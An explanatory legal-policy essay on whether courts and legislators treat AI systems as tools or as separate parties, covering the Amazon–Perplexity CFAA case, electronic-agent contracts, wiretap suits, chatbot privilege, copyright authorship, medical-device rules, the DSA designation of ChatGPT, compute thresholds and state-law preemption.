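The EU's 2024 directive names software as a product because its drafters wanted software covered. But most of the rules that AI companies faced in 2026 were written with other technologies in mind. Legislators had defined a hacker, an eavesdropper, an author or a search engine, and judges and officials later had to decide whether the definition covered AI, as the English court did with the telephone in 1880. In many of these disputes, the main question was whether the AI was somebody's tool or a separate party.

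### An assistant that shops on Amazon

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It punishes "whoever" intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization, and victims can also sue under it.

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

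Precedent seemed to favour Amazon. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Power Ventures, a company that logged in to Facebook with passwords its customers had given it (Jones Day, 2026). The court held that Facebook could still shut the company out, and that the company broke the 1986 Act by continuing after a cease-and-desist letter. When the Amazon case reached the same court in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy", according to a report on the investor site Stockopedia. Another judge said the 1986 Act was "not really built" to consider AI.

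On 4 August the panel ruled for Perplexity. The main step in its reasoning was that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Because "whoever" means a person, the judges asked which person had accessed Amazon's computers and concluded that it was the user. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have made ordinary customers criminals for using an AI browser.

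Perplexity built the assistant and steered it from its own servers, so calling it a tool does not settle whether it was the user's tool or Perplexity's. The deciding fact was that only the user's machine had contacted Amazon's. An assistant that did the same shopping from its maker's data centre might therefore break the Act. In comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman compares the ruling with the Cablevision case, where the court held that the customer who pressed the button had made the recording. He expects judges to look harder at how much the developer does and, at some undefined point, to treat the developer as the one who acted.

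The result suits the purpose of the Act, because a customer who signs in to her own account with her own password is not a hacker, even if software then operates the account for her. EFF, which filed a brief in the case, thinks the court was right on the law and the technology. Amazon's complaint that it had plainly refused permission is closer to contract law, and the judges noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service.

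Amazon first asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then relied on its contract terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use. Amazon compares such assistants to food delivery apps, which in its view must respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In an amended complaint, it also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation is about which machines contacted Amazon's,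 Amazon is disputing the fact on which the ruling was based.

### Who is bound by what the agent buys

Suppose a customer tells an AI assistant to buy one box of printer paper for under $30, and it orders ten boxes for $280. Two laws from the early days of online shopping, not the 1986 Act, bear on whether she must pay. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, and Congress passed a similar federal statute, E-SIGN, in 2000. Both were meant to reassure businesses that a contract made by computer was as valid as one on paper.

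The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model state law, and the federal E-SIGN Act define an electronic agent as a program that can start or respond to a transaction "without review or action by an individual". Under the model law, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew its terms. Under the federal act, using an electronic agent does not invalidate a contract, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The official comments to the model law treat an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, so its acts count as that person's.

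The customer has therefore probably bought ten boxes. The model law's exception for mistakes covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing 10 instead of 1 into a shop's order form. Here, the customer's own software made the error while dealing with the shop's software. Unless the shop takes returns, she has to rely on the general law of mistake, which mostly helps a buyer when the seller knew or should have known that something had gone wrong. She could also try to recover the money from the assistant's maker, subject to its terms.

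American courts have hardly begun to apply the 1999 and 2000 clauses to generative AI, but two foreign decisions give an idea of how courts approach such cases. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had exploited an obvious mistake, the judges examined what the programmer had known when he wrote the program. That works for a program that follows fixed rules, but when a generative AI system places an order, nobody at the company that built it chose that purchase, so there may be no such state of mind to examine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misstatement of a refund rule, rejecting its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

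The comments on the model law anticipate something like today's assistants. They mention software that might one day learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Few customers who let an assistant shop for them are likely to know that this definition covers it. The definition is still a sensible starting point, because sellers could hardly accept orders from software if buyers were free to disown them. But it was written for programs whose mistakes users could usually predict.

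### Listening in on a pizza order

The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 forbids tapping a telephone line and reading or learning the contents of a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved. Another section forbids secretly recording confidential conversations. A person who sues and wins can collect $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. The legislature was worried about wiretaps and hidden microphones, but it wrote more generally of new devices and techniques for eavesdropping.

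Businesses now hire AI companies to answer or transcribe their telephone calls. In *Thomas v. Papa John's*, Crowell & Moring reports, the Ninth Circuit confirmed in 2025 that only a third party can be liable for eavesdropping, so a business cannot be liable for eavesdropping on its own calls with customers. An eavesdropping claim over these calls therefore depends on whether the AI company is a third party or an extension of the business, like a tape recorder.

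Federal judges in California apply two tests to decide whether an AI company that handles a client's calls is eavesdropping under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). Under the "extension" test, a company that handles the call only for its client is treated like a tape recorder the client uses. Under the "capability" test, the company is an eavesdropper if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, such as improving its models, even if it never does. On 10 February 2025 a judge let callers sue Google over its call assistant in *Ambriz v. Google*. She rejected arguments that Google only supplied a tool and that it did not train its models on the calls, and she counted a smartphone as a telephone instrument (Goodwin, 2025). Six months later Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test in a suit over an assistant that took pizza orders by telephone, according to Duane Morris'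 *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025).

The result may differ if the customer types the same order. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (July 2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim about a company that ran the chat window on a shoe seller's website. Fisher Phillips explains that one reason was that the plaintiff had no evidence of an unauthorised connection to a "telephone wire, line, cable, or instrument". The customer's expectation of privacy is much the same whether she speaks or types, so the difference comes from the 1967 law's wording and hardly at all from its purpose.

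In *Popa v. Microsoft*, decided after *Ambriz*, the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit over website tracking because the plaintiff had suffered no actual harm. *Popa* is about who has been harmed enough to sue in federal court, while *Ambriz* is about what counts as eavesdropping, although *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025) sees a direct conflict between them. A caller whose spoken credit card number ends up on an AI company's servers can probably show more harm than a shopper whose mouse movements were recorded.

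The capability test is awkward to apply to AI companies because almost any of them could in principle learn from the calls it handles. But companies can avoid this problem in straightforward ways. A vendor can promise by contract not to use the calls for itself and build its system so that it can't, or the business can announce the software at the start of the call and ask for consent. The old law works fairly well in that respect, but its damages fit less well. A pizzeria that takes 1,000 calls without an announcement could face claims of $5 million over orders that nobody thought secret.

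Private lawyers brought AI under the Act through lawsuits, without a decision by a regulator or legislature. In May 2026, Holland & Knight (2026) described these suits as still at an early stage. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* (2026) reports that judges disagree about whether the 1967 law applies to the internet at all, and that only the legislature or a definitive appeals ruling is likely to settle the question. California's Senate voted in June 2025 to exempt ordinary commercial uses, but the Assembly did not pass the bill that year.

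### Whether a chat with an AI is privileged

Courts face a similar choice when a party to a lawsuit has discussed the case with a chatbot and the other side wants to read the transcript. Two protections might apply. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material people prepare for a lawsuit.

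Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out possible defences after he knew he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these conversations. Rakoff (2026), the trial judge in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them. Attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on them and disclose them to third parties, including the authorities. The documents were not work product because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Judge Rakoff wrote, Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent, as an accountant sometimes does.

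On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his ruling, a federal judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil suit by a woman representing herself. The International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* quotes the Michigan judge's finding that AI programs "are tools, not persons". Giving information to ChatGPT was therefore not a disclosure to the woman's opponent. In June a Texas business court reached a similar result for a company's ChatGPT conversations, after the judge had read them privately, according to Foley & Lardner (2026).

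The choice between "tool" and "third party" probably had less effect on these two rulings than the significant impact Paul, Weiss suggests it may have on such rulings. Showing a document to almost any outsider destroys attorney-client privilege, but work product loses its protection only if it reaches an opponent or is likely to. Warner was also acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. Rakoff said that calling Claude mere software would not help Heppner, since nobody thinks notes are privileged just because they are in an online word processor.

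His point about confidentiality is easier to dispute, because lawyers routinely use email and email companies can read messages too. Bridget McCormack, formerly of the Michigan Supreme Court, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs an AI company that serves courts, argued in April 2026 that *Heppner* gets privilege wrong because the machine is not the other party to a conversation. A reply published by the Northern District of New York Federal Court Bar Association defends the ruling by arguing that the machine is the other party. Unlike the shopping dispute, this question came up only after people had typed in confidential information. Heppner seems not to have realized that prosecutors might read the conversations.

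### A picture with no author

Copyright law has the longest public record on whether a machine is more than a tool. The Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship" and gives the copyright first to the author, but does not define "author". In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture that he said his AI system had made on its own, and he named the system as the author. The Copyright Office refused to register it.

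In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a work whose listed author was a machine. Judge Patricia Millett based her opinion on several provisions of the Copyright Act. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, rights can pass to the author's widow or children, and an owner must sign to transfer them. A machine has no life span, family or signature, and the Act treats machines as equipment wherever it mentions them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

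The ruling settles that an AI system cannot be an author. It does not decide how much a person must contribute to be one, because Thaler had told the Office that he contributed nothing creative. In January 2025 the Office advised that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to be its authors. It had already refused to register an image for which Jason Allen had written more than 600 prompts, and Allen sued.

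In the United States, copyright requires a human author, so anyone may copy a picture that no human had a creative part in. CONTU, the commission that recommended copyright for software in 1978, also considered works made with computers. It compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and saw no need to change the law. The rule fits the purpose of copyright, which is to encourage people to create, since a machine needs no encouragement. The people who build and run the machine may need some, which is why a British Act of 1988 gave the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for it. The American rule should also apply to a program that a model wrote unaided, so a company may hold no copyright in such code, even though Congress extended copyright to software in 1980 partly to protect investment in software.

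### Devices and licences

A chatbot that answers medical questions can fall under federal law on medical devices. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over these devices in 1938 and added review before sale in 1976. A product is a device if its maker intends it for use "in the diagnosis of disease", or for treating or preventing disease. An app sold for spotting skin cancer in photographs therefore needs the FDA's permission. A general chatbot that gives an opinion on the same photograph usually does not, provided that its maker says it is not for diagnosis. OpenAI said this about ChatGPT Health when it introduced the service in January 2026.

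Intended use is a reasonable test for most goods, because a kitchen knife should not need medical approval just because somebody could perform surgery with it. The test also works well for specialised AI, and the FDA has cleared more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them for reading medical images. It works badly for general models, because people ask them about their symptoms regardless of any disclaimer. Congress excluded some health software in 2016, including programs that help doctors who can check the reasoning themselves, and in January 2026 the FDA issued guidance that eased its approach to those programs. Neither change addressed patients who ask a chatbot directly. In that case, whether the product counts as a medical device depends largely on its disclaimer, and there has been little public argument about whether it should.

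State licensing laws govern the person who gives the advice. They reserve medicine and law for people who have passed the required examinations, to keep out the incompetent and the fraudulent. Pennsylvania's suit over chatbots that allegedly posed as doctors uses its medical licensing law against impostors, the oldest of these targets. A chatbot that openly gives legal help as software is a harder case. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a case she had already settled.

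In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in wills and leases, amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature excluded software from the definition of practising law if it clearly tells users that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and the appeals court set the ruling aside. The exclusion was written for programs that fill in forms, but its wording covers software in general and would probably cover a chatbot that carried this notice.

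### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT poses to minors, mental well-being and elections, among other things. It must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

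The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". Vermeulen and Lemoine proposed this category for ChatGPT in 2023, when it was about to gain access to the web, as they note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). OpenAI had accepted the general duties of a search engine in its reports since 2024. Few labels given to AI were publicly discussed for so long before they were applied. OpenAI counts 159.1 million search users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

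*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out that the designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversations. A 15-year-old who spends months telling a chatbot about hurting himself may never trigger a web search, though his conversations are the sort of risk to minors that the Digital Services Act lists. Stan adds that calling ChatGPT a platform would have brought a liability shield with it. That is doubtful, because the EU shield protects hosts from liability for what their users supply, and the model writes its own replies. The search engine designation brings useful scrutiny to one function while the Commission works out how far the duties extend to the rest.

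### The inherited categories in one place

People have argued publicly over some legal labels, such as those for shopping agents, authorship and search, and a legislature can examine and reject the reasons given for them. The rules on electronic agents and intended use have attracted much less argument, so there is less pressure to revisit them.

| Law | Year | Label given to the AI | Practical effect | Who could change it |
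|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-device law | 1938, 1976 | A device only if the maker intends a medical use | General chatbots mostly avoid review before sale | The FDA, within limits, or Congress |
| Work-product and privilege rules | Judge-made; work product since 1947 | A tool in some courts, a third party in another | Opponents may be able to read a litigant's chats | Judges and the bodies that write court rules |
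| California Invasion of Privacy Act | 1967 | An eavesdropper, if its maker could use the calls itself | Suits for $5,000 per violation | The state legislature or its supreme court |
| Copyright Act | 1976 | Equipment, never an author | Anyone may copy work with no human author | Congress |
| Medical and legal licensing | Varies; 1985 for Pennsylvania's medical law | An unlicensed practitioner, if it poses as a licensed one | Suits by states, and attempts by private parties | State legislatures and, for legal practice, state supreme courts |
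| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 1986 | The user's tool | Websites must rely on contracts and blocking | Congress or the Supreme Court |
| Electronic-agent clauses | 1999, 2000 | An electronic agent | Purchases generally bind the user | State legislatures and Congress |
| EU Digital Services Act | 2022 | A very large online search engine | Risk assessments and audits for the search function | The Commission, the EU's courts or its legislature |

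## Categories written for AI, and the case for older general law

In August 2026, the European Commission labelled ChatGPT a search engine under a law that legislators finished before the chatbot existed. Legislators have also written categories for AI itself. Courts applying these don't have to guess whether the drafters had AI in mind, but the drafters may still have been wrong about what AI would become.

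### The EU's two labels

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or if its maker intends it for a use on a list. Gornitzky's *EU AI Omnibus Enters into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and justice as examples. The maker of a high-risk system must check its training data, keep records and make sure people can oversee it.

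This label depends on purpose, so it has the same weakness as the American definition of a medical device. Suppose a manager pastes forty job applications into a general chatbot, which its maker did not sell for hiring, and asks it to rank them. Under the Act, anyone who uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on the maker's duties, which the manager might not expect.

The other label, for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", was added late. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member states added one after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The original scheme, though written specifically for AI, was therefore out of date before it became law.

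A model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. It can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as carrying systemic risk, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users.

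### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

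The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used cost thresholds, covering models whose training computing cost more than $100 million and models distilled from them for more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the final law, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

| Label | What brings someone under it | Who can move the line |
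|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk system | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | The Commission, within limits |
| EU: model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The Commission |
| California: large frontier developer | A model above 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million | The legislature |
| New York: large frontier developer | Much the same as California | The legislature |

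### A model that passes under the line

Two models from 2024 illustrate the difficulty with counting operations. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter the model uses on each token, or word fragment, of training text. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

DeepSeek's V3 is a larger model on paper, with 671 billion parameters, but its design sends each token through only about 37 billion of them. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

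6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Llama's training compute was nearly four times the EU's threshold, while V3's was a third of it. Yet in DeepSeek's published comparison, the two models tied at about 88.5% on a broad test of knowledge, and V3 scored 59% to Llama's 51% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further, using about 5% more chip time. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It scored 80% on the 2024 questions of a hard American school mathematics competition, up from V3's 39%. Each answer takes far more computation, but the threshold counts only the computation used in training, so R1 stayed well below it.

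Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that examples of this kind make compute thresholds a poor guide to risk. In a paper that year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler in effect replied that a developer can estimate the operations before training begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. They recommend using the operation count as a first filter, followed by tests. This defends the EU's version well, because the Commission can designate a model like R1 anyway. The argument works less well for California, where officials have no such power.

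Only a handful of models had passed 10²⁵ operations when the negotiators chose that threshold, but the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 by June 2025. As computing gets cheaper, the label will also cover models that nobody considers exceptional.

### What the EU has already changed

The EU amended the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules applied. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending regulation was signed on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

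The main reason for the delay was missing technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the Act, and without one it has to guess whether it does. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research counts one finished standard by October 2026.

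Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, since the demanding rules remain and will only arrive later. That is mostly right about the delay, but one amendment did correct a category. Machines containing AI had fallen under both the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation. Legislators found that the two might overlap and moved machinery to a part of the Act that leaves most requirements to the older machinery law, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* on euaiact.com.

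### The attempts to override state AI laws

In the United States, the argument has been over whether states may write their own categories for AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Hung, in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), reads that vote as a clear rejection of central control. Supporters tried again that December through the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for such a provision.

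President Trump then acted alone with an order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Such an order has much less force than a statute, because a president cannot displace state law without authority from Congress. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of these moves on roughly that ground (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a national framework by the end of the year, Proskauer reports.

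The most careful attempt was a June 2026 draft by two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that it left state laws "of general applicability" alone.

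The draft would have made each state law's survival depend on a new category, "development". It would clearly have overridden California's reporting duties for developers. The negligence suit by the mother whose son took a chatbot's advice would have survived, because it rests on general law. A state law requiring chatbots to discourage self-harm is harder to classify. It concerns how a company treats its customers, but the company would probably comply by training the model differently, which might count as development. Courts might have spent years deciding what "development" covers, as they have with "swap".

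In July, Trahan and Obernolte put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Many Democrats still refused to accept its limits on the states. Adam Thierer, who favours light regulation, said there could be no national framework without such limits (quoted in Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

The November elections changed the bargaining by giving Democrats, from January, at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By 4 December Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would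 also require a licence before release.

None of the bills has passed, so the state laws stand. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need some 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

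### Horses and architecture

Lawyers were debating whether a new technology needs its own law before the AI bills. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on internet law that its subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". Courts have decided many cases about horse sales, people kicked by horses and prizes at horse shows. A course that collected these cases would teach little, he argued, because the principles belong to contract, tort and property. He thought lawyers should get the general rules right and then apply them to networks. He warned that errors in legislation are common, and "never more so than when the technology is galloping forward".

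Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, answered in 1999 that general rules depend on background facts that are not written into them. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children is largely self-enforcing. The operator of a 1990s website could not see its visitors, so the same ban protected far fewer children online. Lessig called these background facts "architecture". Online, architecture consists mostly of software, which people can redesign and a government can regulate.

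Lessig's reply applies to AI with some force, because the Singapore ruling on two programs' cryptocurrency trades relied on a programmer's state of mind, a background fact that generative AI may remove. Easterbrook could fairly respond that judges can adjust the law of mistake without a statute on AI, and perhaps they will.

### Doing less

Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the fullest recent case on Easterbrook's side. It describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press to chatbots, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. Dickinson gives three reasons to expect the legislation to be bad: lawmakers can't gather the knowledge they need, the companies they mean to restrain are organised and will help write the rules, and agencies revise rules so slowly that the rules outlast the facts they were based on. One of his examples is Mississippi's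 age-verification law, which led the small network Bluesky to leave the state because it couldn't comply. He wants legal change to be "rare, modest, and general", with courts applying the ordinary law of fraud, injury and contract.

The EU's missing standards and the 10²⁵ threshold are good evidence for his view. The history of online services counts against it, because ordinary libel law produced the Prodigy ruling and Congress had to pass a special statute to undo it.

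Lawsuits also come only after the harm is done. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1984 that they are a weak deterrent when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or when victims can't trace the harm to anyone. Both may be true of an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen. The old law seems adequate for a false statement about a solar company, where usually neither condition applies.

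Supporters of tailored statutes can also point to the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. There was no federal law on unsafe models, so officials used export law. If legislators hold back, officials may use the closest existing power they have. This is the best argument against Dickinson's position, and it applies even if he is right that most technology statutes are bad.

### Asking judges to hold back

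Two law professors, Michael Abramowicz and John Duffy, agree with Dickinson that legislators should wait for experience, but they don't think the old law is ready. *Major Technological Questions* (2024) starts from the major questions doctrine, under which the Ninth Circuit demanded clear authority from Congress in the Kalshi case. Abramowicz and Duffy would extend the idea to courts and to technology. They argue that if a statute or precedent seems to cover an invention that the legislature or court never considered, and applying it would seriously hinder the invention, a judge should decline to apply it unless the legislature's intention is clear. They doubt, for example, that old cases on libel and copyright contain the right rules for AI.

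One historical example is the aeroplane. An old maxim gave a landowner everything above his land, up to the heavens, which would have made every flight a trespass. In *United States v. Causby* (1946) the Supreme Court said the maxim had "no place in the modern world". Congress had helped by opening the upper air to the public twenty years earlier. The Court did not drop the maxim entirely, and held that the Causbys were entitled to compensation because military planes had flown so low over their North Carolina farm that some 150 chickens died of fright.

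Abramowicz and Duffy call their approach a one-way ratchet against regulation. The Kalshi case suggests that it would not always work that way, because the Ninth Circuit's ruling left Nevada free to enforce its gambling law. When a judge refuses to apply one old category, another usually applies. Abramowicz and Duffy acknowledge a related exception for businesses that need a licence to operate, but the same thing can happen outside licensing.

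Their approach would help most where the old law threatens an entire technology and the harm is small or reversible. The telephone of 1880 would have qualified, since Parliament could have legislated within a year or two if it wanted a monopoly. Applying the approach to the mother's claim in the chatbot case would mean asking whether the claim would hold back chatbots in general or only make one company add an alert.

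### Keeping a label correctable

If old categories and new ones both go wrong, it matters how easily somebody can fix them. Lawmakers have tried at least five devices.

An expiry date is meant to make the legislature reconsider the law. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which authorised the Commerce Department's controls on dual-use goods, expired in 1994, but President Clinton declared an emergency and continued the controls under a different statute. Apart from a short revival of the Act in 2000 and 2001, the controls, including the department's 1996 encryption rules, relied on emergency powers until Congress passed a new Act in 2018. An expiry date works only if officials can't carry on without the law. The three-year limit in the June draft on state AI laws might have worked better, because the states would have regained their powers if Congress did nothing.

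A definition by function is meant to survive changes in equipment. Britain's 1869 definition of a telegraph was functional, and so it covered the telephone. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 also defined services by function, whatever wires a company uses. It separated "telecommunications", which means carrying a customer's information unchanged, from "information services", which process it. Broadband does some of both. The Federal Communications Commission classed it as an information service in 2002, as telecommunications in 2015, as an information service again in 2017 and as telecommunications again in 2024. The definitions stayed in place, but the classification changed with the party in the White House. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit held that broadband is an information service.

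The Iowa markets operated under no-action letters for decades. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave one to Upstart, a lender that used machine learning and data on borrowers' education and jobs, when it was unclear how fair-lending law would apply to such models. Upstart reported that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. In 2022 it asked the Bureau to end the arrangement because it wanted to change its model without waiting for a review.

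Test regimes, often called sandboxes, let companies try a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in 2020 that companies admitted to it later raised about 15% more capital than similar ones not yet admitted. The difference may reflect the regulator's approval as much as anything it learned from the tests. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, and EY notes that the 2026 amendments moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027.

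The last device is a threshold that officials can move. In the 1990s American exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to countries such as China and Russia, and the President could raise the limit as ordinary machines improved. In 1996 it stood at 2,000 million operations a second for military buyers. Apple's G4 desktop computer exceeded it in 1999. The White House had announced a higher limit that summer, but Congress had required a six-month wait before any increase. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 million, nearly a hundred times the 1996 figure, though increases usually came some months after computers in the shops had passed the old limit.

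The European Commission can change its 10²⁵ threshold in much the same way. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.
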